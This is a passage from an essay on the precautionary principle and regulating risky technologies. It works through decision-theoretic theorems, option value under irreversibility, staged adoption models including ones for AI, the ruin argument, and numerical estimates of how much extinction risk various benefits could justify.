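The benefits of each new chemical may justify approving it, because it is below the threshold on its own. But the chemicals together exceed the threshold, so the agency must prefer the existing methods.

Stefánsson infers that the agency could not safely judge each chemical when a farmer applied to use it. It would have to consider together every chemical that anybody might ever propose, which is impossible. An agency could avoid part of this difficulty by keeping a running total and refusing further approvals once the total reached the threshold, much as governments cap total emissions of a pollutant. The crop chemical might then be approved only because its maker applied first. That would be unfair to the second applicant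 and might use up the allowance on the less valuable product, but neither problem seems bad enough to discredit the rule.

Defenders of precaution can respond to his results by giving up transitivity, judging policies only in combination, or refusing even small trade-offs. They can also reserve the principle for cases where nobody can say which option is more likely to cause a catastrophe, though he believes such complete ignorance almost never occurs. Finally, they can question his technical assumption that the chance of a catastrophe can always be raised far enough to trigger precaution, for example by using more of a chemical. Steel told him that he takes the results to show which parts of standard decision theory a defender must reject.

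### Swapping two catastrophes

Stefánsson's proofs still use a preference relation to compare options. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart attempts what Boyer-Kassem doubted was possible. He replaces the preference relation with a choice function, which identifies the acceptable options in any available set. Two options can both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because nothing settles which is better. The theorems don't require every pair of events to be ranked by likelihood, or even an acceptable option to remain acceptable when other options are removed.

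In his first theorem, simple precaution is a rule with two clauses. An option is unacceptable if an available alternative is less likely to end in catastrophe. If two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe, both are acceptable. According to the theorem, this rule contradicts covariance, even without assuming dominance or total order.

The proof requires two catastrophes, one worse than the other, such as a plague that kills half of humanity and one that kills everyone. The numbers below are only illustrative.

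| | No catastrophe | Half of humanity dies | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Option Y | 90% | 3% | 7% |

Both options carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable under the second clause. But X is Y with the chances of the two plagues swapped, which makes the worse plague less likely. Under covariance, only X is acceptable, which contradicts the second clause.

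This is a sound objection to the second clause, which is hard to believe even without it. Nobody who cares about catastrophes should be indifferent between a 3% and a 7% chance of extinction just because the total chance of some catastrophe is the same. Stewart concedes in a footnote that defenders may reject the clause and use other considerations when the totals are equal, such as which option's catastrophes would be less bad, much as the lexical rule uses ordinary value to break ties.

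The first theorem therefore shows little about trade-offs. A defender could drop the second clause and still hold that no benefit justifies a greater chance of catastrophe.

### Never acceptable, or acceptable at least once

Stewart's second theorem directly addresses trade-offs. It uses qualified precaution, which has no clause about ties, and a condition that is related to the Archimedean condition but much weaker.

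| | Qualified precaution | Trade-off condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of options it covers | Every pair in which each option has one possible catastrophe, and neither catastrophe is a better choice than the other | At least one pair with the same possible outcomes, exactly one of them catastrophic |
| Likelihoods | Neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to cause it | No outcome is negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe |
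| Verdict on the riskier option | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

In any pair of options that satisfies the trade-off condition, the riskier option is acceptable under that condition but not under qualified precaution, which proves that the two conflict.

Boyer-Kassem had already said that precaution conflicts directly with the Archimedean condition, without any elaborate set of assumptions, and Stewart agrees that his own theorem confirms this. The theorem also rules out some ways of avoiding the conflict. A defender of precaution can't blame it on exact offsetting, transitivity, or an assumption that all outcomes are comparable, because Stewart uses none of these. Appealing to incommensurability therefore doesn't make it possible for a rule to forbid all trades of this kind and still allow one.

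However, the theorem gives no reason to allow a trade-off. Someone can consistently reject the trade-off condition, and an opponent who calls that irrational needs a separate argument. Boyer-Kassem concludes about Peterson's theorem that whether to accept such trades depends on how people value outcomes, and that seems right for this theorem too.

Stewart describes his condition as weaker than Stefánsson's. It is weaker in two respects, because a single pair of options is enough and the riskier option need only be acceptable rather than at least as good. But it is stronger in another, because the added risk must be large enough to trigger precaution in one step, whereas Stefánsson's condition requires only small increases, which transitivity then joins together. A defender of the precautionary principle can therefore accept many small trades and still reject Stewart's condition. However,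 they can't keep accepting small trades indefinitely, because Stefánsson's theorem applies once the trades add up.

### From an operation to extinction

Everyday medicine makes the trade-off condition look obviously true. Suppose a patient in constant pain can have an operation that would probably cure it, with these chances over the next year:

| | Cured | Still in pain | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
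| No operation | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| Operation | 90% | 8% | 2% |

The operation doubles the patient's chance of dying, but many people would reasonably choose it. If death is the catastrophe and one percentage point is a large enough increase, this pair satisfies Stewart's condition, and qualified precaution would forbid the operation.

Public decisions can have the same structure. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes the first trial in people of an anti-inflammatory antibody, which left six healthy volunteers critically ill at a London hospital in 2006. That is a reason to run such trials more carefully. Each first trial adds some chance of death for a benefit that goes mostly to others, but it would be hard to conclude that nobody should ever test a new medicine on people.

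A defender can answer that a single death is not the kind of catastrophe the principle covers. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper on genetically modified organisms, limits the principle to actions suspected of risking severe global harm to health or the environment, and requires scientific near-certainty that such actions are safe before they go ahead. On this reading, the patient may have the operation and the hospital may run the trial. The trade-off condition then applies only to global catastrophes, so the medical examples no longer support it.

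There are good reasons not to extend the trade-offs accepted in surgery and clinical trials to extinction. A surgical patient agrees to the risk, receives the benefit, and would have died eventually without the operation. If a trial goes wrong, other people survive to learn from it and compensate the families, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do either. Most of the people who lost their chance of a life would also never have agreed to the gamble.

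But these differences show only that extinction is much worse than a single death, not that no benefit could ever justify making it more likely. With eight billion people alive, raising the probability of extinction from 1% to 2% adds 80 million expected deaths, even if one ignores future generations. A technology that saved ten million lives a year would make up for that loss in eight years. Someone who counts only people now alive might accept the exchange, while someone who also counts future generations would probably refuse it. Rejecting the trade-off condition for increases of a full percentage point therefore has a drawback, but perhaps a small one, because so few benefits are large enough to outweigh such an increase.

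A much smaller increase in the probability of extinction, such as one in a million, amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A rule that treated this increase as sufficient grounds for prohibition would prohibit the same technology, although the technology would save more than a thousand times as many people in its first year. If future generations matter enough, prohibition might still be right, but it would then follow from a judgement about how much they matter.

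Defenders can avoid such cases by calling such a small risk negligible, but they then have to explain why it is negligible. One suggestion is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no more probable than the natural risk of the same kind. In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson endorse Peterson's objections that some natural risks, such as radon, are far from negligible, and that the suggestion can't be applied to risks that do not occur in nature. Many of the dangers people fear from new technologies do not occur in nature.

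A technology may add to one danger of extinction but reduce another by more. The total probability of extinction then falls, so a defender who counts all the dangers together can approve the technology without accepting any trade-off. Rejecting the condition only rules out accepting a higher overall chance of extinction for the sake of other goods.

Stefánsson thinks that people already make this kind of trade. He observed in 2018 that most people happily supported research on artificial intelligence, despite warnings that it might cause a catastrophe, because it promised fewer traffic deaths, less pollution and better medical diagnoses. This is weak evidence for the trade-off condition. Many of those people may have doubted the warnings, and so not knowingly accepted the risk. Others objected, and a 2023 open letter that Stewart cites called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Even widespread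 support would not show that the trade was acceptable to the people it might harm.

A limit on the total risk of extinction seems the most defensible position. Below the limit, a society could accept small increases in risk for large benefits. It would not exceed the limit for any ordinary benefit, and it would keep a running total so that separate approvals could not add up unnoticed. This gives up the trade-off condition only near the limit, which is easier to accept than rejecting every trade. However, someone must estimate the total and choose the limit, and the rule still has the problem of sharp cut-offs that Stefánsson raised in his later trilemma.

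### Rules outside the theorems

These theorems concern rules for choosing between options, so they do not apply to a requirement that regulators consult widely, or to Steel's requirement that regulators avoid decision rules that uncertainty would paralyse. David Resnik, whom Stewart quotes, has called Peterson's result "a proof against a straw man" for this sort of reason. That seems too harsh, because many defenders want the principle to select policies.

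Peterson himself thinks precaution can still serve as a rule about what to believe. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* reports two of the ideas behind his view, that researchers should prefer false alarms to missed dangers and that a precautionary assessment should consider every expert's opinion. A regulator could follow this advice when estimating the probability of harm and then choose by expected value. The choice would satisfy all of Peterson's conditions, because only the estimates would be cautious. But when weighing benefits, the regulator has to remember that the estimates already lean towards danger. Otherwise, a hidden safety margin will decide cases that people believe were decided by the evidence.

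Rules that apply precaution and trade-offs one after the other do select options. Stewart suspects that the contradiction arises from applying both at once, and his two-step rule applies trade-offs first. He also mentions the possibility of using qualified precaution itself as the second step, so that it applies only to options that remain after the first.

This combination is consistent, but it accepts some options that qualified precaution would forbid, so it does not satisfy both conditions in Stewart's second theorem. The lexical rule, which puts catastrophe first, satisfies qualified precaution but violates the trade-off condition. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) point out that ordinary expected utility theory is a special case of their lexical model, so someone who defends the lexical rule can still weigh costs and benefits in the usual way when no catastrophe is at stake.

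## Whether irreversibility favours waiting

So far we have assumed that the regulator must choose once between permitting the technology and restricting it. But regulators can often postpone the decision while scientists study the hazard. If permitting the technology might cause irreversible damage, and better information is coming, even a regulator who is not averse to risk has a reason to wait.

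### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that irreversibility can favour waiting, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. If it leaves the valley alone this year, it can still build next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Comparing the average costs and benefits of building today omits option value, which is the value of being able to decide after learning more, and the government keeps that ability only by not building yet.

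A two-period version of the regulator's choice illustrates the argument. Suppose the technology has a 5% chance of being hazardous, and its damage would be irreversible. If it is harmless, waiting one period to permit it reduces its benefit from 100 to 70.

| Choice | Harmless (95%) | Hazardous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | +100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +70 | 0 | 66.5 |
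| Wait, learn nothing, then permit | +70 | −1,000 | 16.5 |
| Restrict permanently | +10 | 0 | 9.5 |

If waiting reveals whether the hazard is real, it is the best choice. The information is worth 50, because it removes a 5% chance of losing 1,000. If the regulator learns nothing, waiting only loses part of the benefit. A moratorium therefore needs to come with fairly good research. For example, a study might never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a real hazard. Waiting for it would beat permitting now only if it would detect a real hazard more than 57% of the time.

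The case for waiting also depends on irreversibility. If the regulator could withdraw a hazardous technology early enough to limit the loss to 100, permitting it now would be worth 90, and waiting would be a mistake.

Waiting also helps when the probability of a hazard is unknown. If research will reveal whether the hazard is real, waiting is better than permitting now when that probability is above about 2.9%, whereas permanent restriction is better than permitting now only above 8.3%. A regulator who knows only that the probability is between 3% and 20% can't choose between permission and permanent restriction, but can tell that waiting is better than both. Uncertainty about the size of the loss also matters less. At a probability of 5%, waiting is better than permitting now if the loss is more than 570, whereas permanent restriction is better only if the loss is more than 1,710. But this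 argument supports a restriction only until the results come in.

### Precautions that cannot be undone

Sunstein bases an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on option value. When a harm would be irreversible and officials know little about its likelihood or size, he thinks they should pay extra to keep their options open while they learn more, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

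He also points out that precautions can involve sunk costs. A country that scraps its coal plants to prevent warming can't get the money back if the warming turns out to be mild. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites a similar observation by the economist Charles Kolstad that nobody can instantly reduce the stock of pollution-control equipment after learning that the damage is low. In the two-period example, waiting is 21.5 better than permitting now, so the regulator should permit the technology if waiting would mean spending more than that on substitute equipment with no other use.

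The option-value argument therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. That is often a restriction. For example, a government can ban a new pesticide and lift the ban later. But restrictions can also have lasting effects, since a country that postpones nuclear power may build coal plants that will run for decades.

In climate policy, both acting and waiting have irreversible costs. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described the choice as a balance between two dangers. Cutting emissions quickly might mean retiring equipment early unnecessarily, while cutting them slowly might mean retiring even more of it in a hurry later. Option value alone doesn't determine which danger is worse.

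### Whether expected knowledge calls for more prevention now

Many harms build up with use of a substance, as asbestosis seems to with exposure to asbestos. Gollier, Jullien and Treich ask whether the prospect of better science should make people use less of such a substance now. They compare two economies in which people start with the same beliefs about how toxic it is. In one, people expect to learn nothing more, while in the other they expect research results before they decide how much to use in the second period.

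The prospect of results has two opposite effects on current use. People who expect to know more later can plan to use the substance freely if it proves harmless and cut back if it doesn't, so they have less reason to give something up now. But because they will use a lot after good news, they expose themselves to more risk overall, and a prudent person prepares for a riskier future by giving something up now.

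Prudence has a technical meaning here, the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. If *v* is the utility function for the second period, prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″ and absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′. The prospect of learning calls for more prevention now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′)

Economists often use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, γ. At a consumption level of *c*, absolute risk aversion is γ/*c* and absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Expecting research would lead someone with a γ of 0.5 to use less of the substance now and someone with a γ of 2 to use more. A γ below 1 also implies that a 1% rise in consumption adds more to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's, which many people would doubt. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions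 "quite restrictive but plausible".

This result is consistent with the two-period example, where the regulator was not averse to risk and permission was harmful because it made the later loss unavoidable. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, using the substance now adds to the later damage even if people remain free to stop. They report that adding an irreversibility constraint leaves their comparison basically unchanged. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to stay more flexible under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh the option value.

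### Lost options and irreplaceable losses

Aldred argued in 2012 that the option-value argument misrepresents both uncertainty and irreversibility, and discussed basing precaution on Keynesian uncertainty and incommensurability instead.

Both criticisms apply to the two-period example. To use it, the regulator needs a probability, or at least a range that lies above 2.9%, and has neither under Knightian uncertainty. The regulator also has to judge how likely research is to find the hazard, which may be just as hard.

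Claude Henry, whose 1974 paper helped found the option-value argument, later came to a similar view of its limits. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, point out that option value and the effect Gollier and colleagues found both belong to the theory of choice under risk, and both depend on uncertainty being resolved later. International statements of the precautionary principle are about uncertainty at the time of decision. Henry and Henry therefore formulate a principle that doesn't involve waiting, under which planners go wrong if they consider only options whose results have probabilities that all current scientific theories agree on.

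One of their examples has two theories, which put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 5%. The theories agree that there is a 50% chance of a result that is either bad or catastrophic. A planner can make an uninsured investment or a hedged one:

| | Catastrophic | Bad | Good | Windfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the first theory | 1% | 49% | 45% | 5% |
| Probability on the second theory | 5% | 45% | 49% | 1% |
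| Uninsured investment | −110 | −10 | +10 | +110 |
| Hedged investment | −20 | −20 | +11 | +11 |

Only the hedged investment has agreed probabilities, so a planner who insisted on them would choose it. Its expected value is −4.5, which is lower than the uninsured investment's on either theory (4 on the first and −4 on the second). Henry and Henry's principle is therefore a reason not to ignore options with uncertain results, not a reason to be cautious. It supports precaution when the ignored option is a protective measure, such as cutting emissions.

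Suppose officials know for certain that a dam will wipe out a species of fish. Waiting has no option value because they have nothing left to learn, yet most people would think the permanence of the loss counts against the dam. On the other hand, a company that signs a ten-year lease on a warehouse gives up options without losing anything irreplaceable.

An economist could reply that the size of the loss already includes its permanence, because people will miss the fish every year from now on. That is a good reply if the loss has a price, but if it doesn't, option value can't explain why permanence matters.

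### Adopting a technology gradually

Regulators can also permit a technology in some uses before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors already using it cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that there won't be one.

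A risk-neutral planner should adopt the technology in a sector once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is in the near future, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage being stuck would cause. The sectors with the least potential for damage adopt first.

In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

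A better technology should spread more slowly, but only where the damage it could do is large. The potential damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and when output is growing fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

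Part of the delay comes from assuming that the two technologies start equally productive. At 2.6% growth, the new one is only about 6% better after ten years, so there is little reason to hurry. Under the model's adoption rule, even the least dangerous sectors should wait about 18 years. If the new technology started 20% more productive, the least dangerous sectors should wait only about three years, and the most dangerous about 35 instead of 43. The case for delaying the most dangerous uses therefore depends less on this assumption than the case for a general delay does.

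The 20% also has a weak basis. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of about 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to include lesser harms. Yet the damage in their example is at most five times a sector's output, which is far from extinction. They say the parameters are hugely uncertain and their conclusions should be treated with caution.

In this model, unregulated firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The wrong sectors might also adopt it first, since disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use at a different rate in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

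### Hazards that only use reveals

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes people more likely to discover a hidden harm.

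Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 15% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 10 per period. Ignoring discounting, adopting it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so without learning nobody should adopt it. But if full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then abandon it if it is, there is an 85% chance of a further benefit of 1. The total expected value is −0.5 + 0.85 = 0.35, so people should try the technology even though they expect a net loss in the first period.

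Gans finds that the prospect of learning changes early adoption in the following ways. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the damage, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

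He therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimist should slow down when adoption is irreversible. They disagree mainly about pessimists and about technologies that people can abandon. Even when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing often favours starting with partial adoption. With the same benefit and damage, an optimist who puts the probability of harm at 8% should start with about 64% adoption instead of full adoption. A pessimist who puts it at 11% should start with about 45% instead of none.

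Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the hazard. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as with medicines and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a test might not reveal whether generative AI will demotivate students, or how a social media algorithm will affect behaviour once millions of people use it.

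If only use can reveal the hazard, waiting in the earlier two-period example is worth 16.5 and permitting now is worth 45. A small trial may be better than both. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals whether the technology is hazardous, does a tenth of the damage if it is, and recovers 3 of the 30 lost to delay if it is not. The trial is then worth 0.95 × 73 − 0.05 × 100, or about 64. But if even a small trial could cause the whole loss, as the release of a self-spreading organism might, the trial would be worth only about 19. Learning by doing is a poor strategy for hazards that nobody can contain, and those are the hazards that the ruin argument for precaution addresses.

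Trials are central to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. In its model, AI developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their products might do, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. A tax based on expected harm doesn't lead to the right amount of testing, because the regulator can't tell how developers will respond to it. Under the best policy, the regulator first either permits a general release or requires a test on a limited group of users. After a test, it decides whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the product.

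How useful this is depends on how much people can learn from a small test. In one version of their formula, a test with 1% of the users needed for certainty has a 10% chance of producing information. In a more favourable version, the chance is 63%. The model also includes harms that appear only in the long run, so some uncertainty remains even after an informative test.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted limited trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, since Britain introduced them in 2015. They also cite the AI company Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before making it more widely available. They report that when regulators don't know how firms learn, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) favour sandboxes whose limits on use change over time.

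These trials are most useful if the regulator can still withdraw the technology afterwards, but withdrawal may become harder as the technology spreads. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, one design may be so far ahead that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. He cites research on nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors at the expense of safety and efficiency. He suggests that governments fund a variety of AI designs, including some that the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if the leading design proves harmful.

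## Whether the risk of irreversible catastrophe can justify restricting a technology

A trial is little use against a hazard that could destroy everything the first time it appears. If a technology might carry such a hazard, some defenders of precaution want governments to restrict it before anyone has seen the harm. Their case needs four premises:

1. There is evidence of a way in which the technology could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
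2. The technology's benefits do not justify the risk.
3. Restricting the technology would lower the total risk of catastrophe.
4. No cheaper measure would lower it as much.

Anyone who accepts all four has a good reason to restrict the technology. The strictest defenders hold that no benefit, however large, justifies even the smallest risk of this kind.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, take the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table, so any good luck that would have come later is worthless. If each bet carries the same small chance of ruin, *p*, the chance of surviving *n* independent bets is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls towards zero as the bets continue. With a 0.1% chance of ruin per exposure, the figures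 are:

| Number of exposures | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Each risk may look reasonable on its own, but someone who accepts one for that reason has the same reason to accept the next. Taleb and colleagues therefore recommend treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They also argue that doubts about scientific models are a reason for precaution. If climate models are unreliable, warming could be milder or more severe than they predict, but the chance of milder warming does not make up for a greater chance of ruin.

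Another argument for restriction is that extinction is infinitely bad because its harm lasts forever, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But then a restriction that left even the slightest chance of extinction would be no better than doing nothing. Treating a single death as infinitely bad has the same flaw. The argument from repetition is stronger because it works even if the loss is finite.

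However, the argument from repetition assumes that the risk from each exposure does not fall over time. If the first exposure carried a 0.1% chance of ruin and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 0.2% no matter how many followed. A society can also accept one risk and refuse the next because the total risk it has already accepted is near a limit. The argument is therefore a good reason to set such a limit, but it does not show that a single one-in-a-million risk is unacceptable.

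Humanity would still face a risk of extinction if it refused every new technology. Suppose natural causes carry a 0.01% chance of extinction each year, and a technology would halve that chance but carries a one-time 0.1% risk of extinction when first used. The technology would offset its own risk in about 20 years, and after that the ruin argument would favour having adopted it.

Taleb and colleagues would probably object to both parts of this example. They point out that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, which suggests that the natural risk is very low. They also distrust interventions meant to prevent ruin, because side effects may create new dangers, and prefer to stop whatever is causing the threat. That advice is sensible for greenhouse gases but doesn't help against an asteroid, because there is no activity to stop.

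### Local and systemic harm

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system, so that it doesn't forbid everything. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car may die, but the mistake doesn't cause other pedestrians to do the same. A new virus, however, can spread from one person to the rest of the world.

They also require the possible harms to be "fat-tailed", meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth is fat-tailed, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people, but human weight is not, because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Pandemics and financial crises are fat-tailed because connections between people or banks let a local shock grow.

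Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power and genetically modified crops differently. They think governments can weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power in the ordinary way, because scientists have studied nuclear accidents extensively and the damage from local use is far from global. They would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power only if countries used it on a very large scale.

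"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" argues for severe limits on genetically modified crops, even on a small scale. These plants can crossbreed with wild ones, after which nobody can separate them. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over enormous areas, and by 2014 almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified. On the paper's account, traditional breeding is safer because it changes plants gradually, and a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it can spread.

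The Parrott Lab, a plant-science laboratory at the University of Georgia, objects that the paper ignores biological constraints and uses formulas with little relevance to biology. Trevor Charles also raised biological questions. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle*, replied that they had not offered the kind of statistical analysis that rests on biological experiments. Their original paper compares asking a biologist about these risks to asking a carpenter about roulette, since knowing how to build the wheel doesn't help calculate the outcome of a long series of bets.

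The comparison with roulette has a weakness. Everyone knows that a roulette wheel has losing numbers, but biologists have to determine whether a modified corn plant could ruin an ecosystem, which depends, for example, on whether it can outcompete wild plants or whether insects can survive on it. A modified gene might spread across the world and do no damage. The distinction between local and systemic harm helps to identify the threats that deserve special caution, but a regulator still needs evidence that what spreads could be catastrophic.

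### Harms that nobody has listed

Such evidence is especially hard to gather for artificial intelligence. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare advanced AI with medicines. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but already knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs. With AI, nobody can list all the harms, so the regulator faces ignorance as well as Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people tend to assume the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

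They also describe the harms as "non-commensurable". AI might help someone design a pathogen, disable a power grid, disrupt air traffic or take control of weapons. Each could happen in a different way and cause a different pattern of losses, so analysts have to find outcomes similar enough to group before they can estimate probabilities. This difficulty is closer to Knight's point that insurers need many similar cases to pool, and it differs from the difficulty of comparing a species with a sum of money.

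Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for adding to the list. One group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. An agency publishes the results, and the process repeats with a new story. The United States already does something similar for terrorism. Its government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner and the wind speed.

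Writing out every step could reduce unfounded fears as well as complacency, because some disasters look less likely once someone has to explain how they would happen. It can also show where to intervene. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include an earlier action that was necessary for the catastrophe. For instance, if a story about a pathogen depends on a laboratory accepting an anonymous order for DNA, checking orders might be a cheaper precaution than restricting AI.

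The probabilities will be less reliable than the stories. Underwriters have no past catastrophes of this kind to check their estimates against, and the probability of one detailed story is a poor guide to the total. If there were 200 separate ways for a technology to cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.01%, the total would be about 2%. A regulator who had read only ten of the stories would estimate the total at 0.1%. The procedure is therefore better at establishing that a threat is credible than at showing that it is small.

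### Who may take the gamble

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion to Taleb and colleagues, but from ethics rather than probability. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people may gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity. He allowed that a leader might stake a great deal to save a country from an even worse fate, but he distinguished this from staking everything to improve a tolerable life, which he believed most technological gambles did.

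Jonas did not base this duty on the rights of future people. That avoids the problem that people who are never born cannot complain, but it requires believing that humanity has a duty to continue existing. Jonas also makes an exception for emergencies, so if a technology could prevent extinction as well as cause it, someone who follows him has to compare the two dangers.

A more familiar argument is that developers of a dangerous technology impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it. Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, writes in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that it is not acceptable "to put others or all of us at risk of serious enough harms", even if the probabilities are known. He also objects to the common assumption that society should adopt a new technology unless someone gives a reason not to.

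Consent cannot be necessary for every risk, since motor traffic is acceptable without the consent of everyone it endangers. But most pedestrians benefit from roads, can vote on the rules of driving, and can claim compensation if a driver injures them. A company developing a technology that could kill everyone keeps much of the profit, and nobody could compensate the victims. Many of those at risk also live in countries that have no say in how the company operates.

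People who would have benefited from the technology can also say that they never agreed to a restriction. A patient waiting for a cure might gladly accept the risk. The argument from consent is therefore a better guide to who should decide than to what they should decide. It is a strong objection to letting developers choose, and so a reason for licensing. An elected government could then accept some risk on its citizens' behalf, though it would have a weaker claim to speak for other countries or future generations.

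### How much risk the benefits could justify

Gardiner's defence of maximin applies only when people care relatively little about what they give up, but restricting some technologies would mean giving up things they care about a great deal. Sunstein wants regulators to consider the best cases as well as the worst, because some technologies may promise "miracles".

Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that modified crops are justified because they would reduce hunger. They compare it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger results from bad policies, and that the United States makes fuel from more than 40% of its corn, which could instead feed about 670 million people. This is a good reply if governments will actually adopt the safer alternative. It is less persuasive when people cannot get the benefit any other way, such as a cure for a disease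 that no other method has cured.

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, given that this progress might speed up economic growth or cause human extinction. Markus' Academy's (2023) summary of one of his lectures describes two models in which a planner chooses whether to use AI. A simplified calculation, with figures that are not from Jones, shows how the answer depends on what people value.

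Suppose a year of life at present consumption has a value of 6, measured in years of consumption. The value of a year with *c* times as much consumption depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion used earlier, which also determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If γ is 1, the year is worth 6 + ln *c*.
- If γ is 2, it is worth 6 + (1 − 1/*c*).
- If γ is 3, it is worth 6 + (1 − 1/*c*²)/2.

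A person who considers only their own life should accept the technology if the probability of extinction is below 1 − (value of life without it)/(value of life with it). This gives the following break-even probabilities:

| What the technology provides | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Ten times the consumption | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| A hundred times the consumption | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
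| A life 50% longer, at present consumption | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If γ is 1, a person would accept almost any risk for enough extra consumption. If γ is 2, no amount of extra consumption could justify a risk above about 14.3%, because a year of life can never be worth more than 7. A longer life can justify a much larger risk than extra consumption can, because the years gained are the same kind of thing as the years extinction would take away, and they don't lose value as people get richer.

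These are very high risks to accept, partly because the calculation assumes that people must take the technology now or never have it. Suppose instead that a ten-year delay would make the technology safe. For someone with 40 years to live and a γ of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption now is worth 40 × 6.9 = 276, while waiting ten years for it is worth 10 × 6 + 30 × 6.9 = 267. The break-even probability falls from 13% when the alternative is a permanent ban to about 3.3% when it is the delay.

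Counting future generations makes the difference much larger. If ten future people count for every person now alive, and each would live for 80 years with the technology, the break-even probability for the delay falls to about 0.16%. This is because extinction would prevent future people from living at all, while a delay that ended before their birth would not harm them. The figure for a permanent ban stays at 13%, because future people would also lose the technology's benefits. Concern for them therefore strengthens the case for delaying a technology until it is safe much more than the case for banning it permanently.

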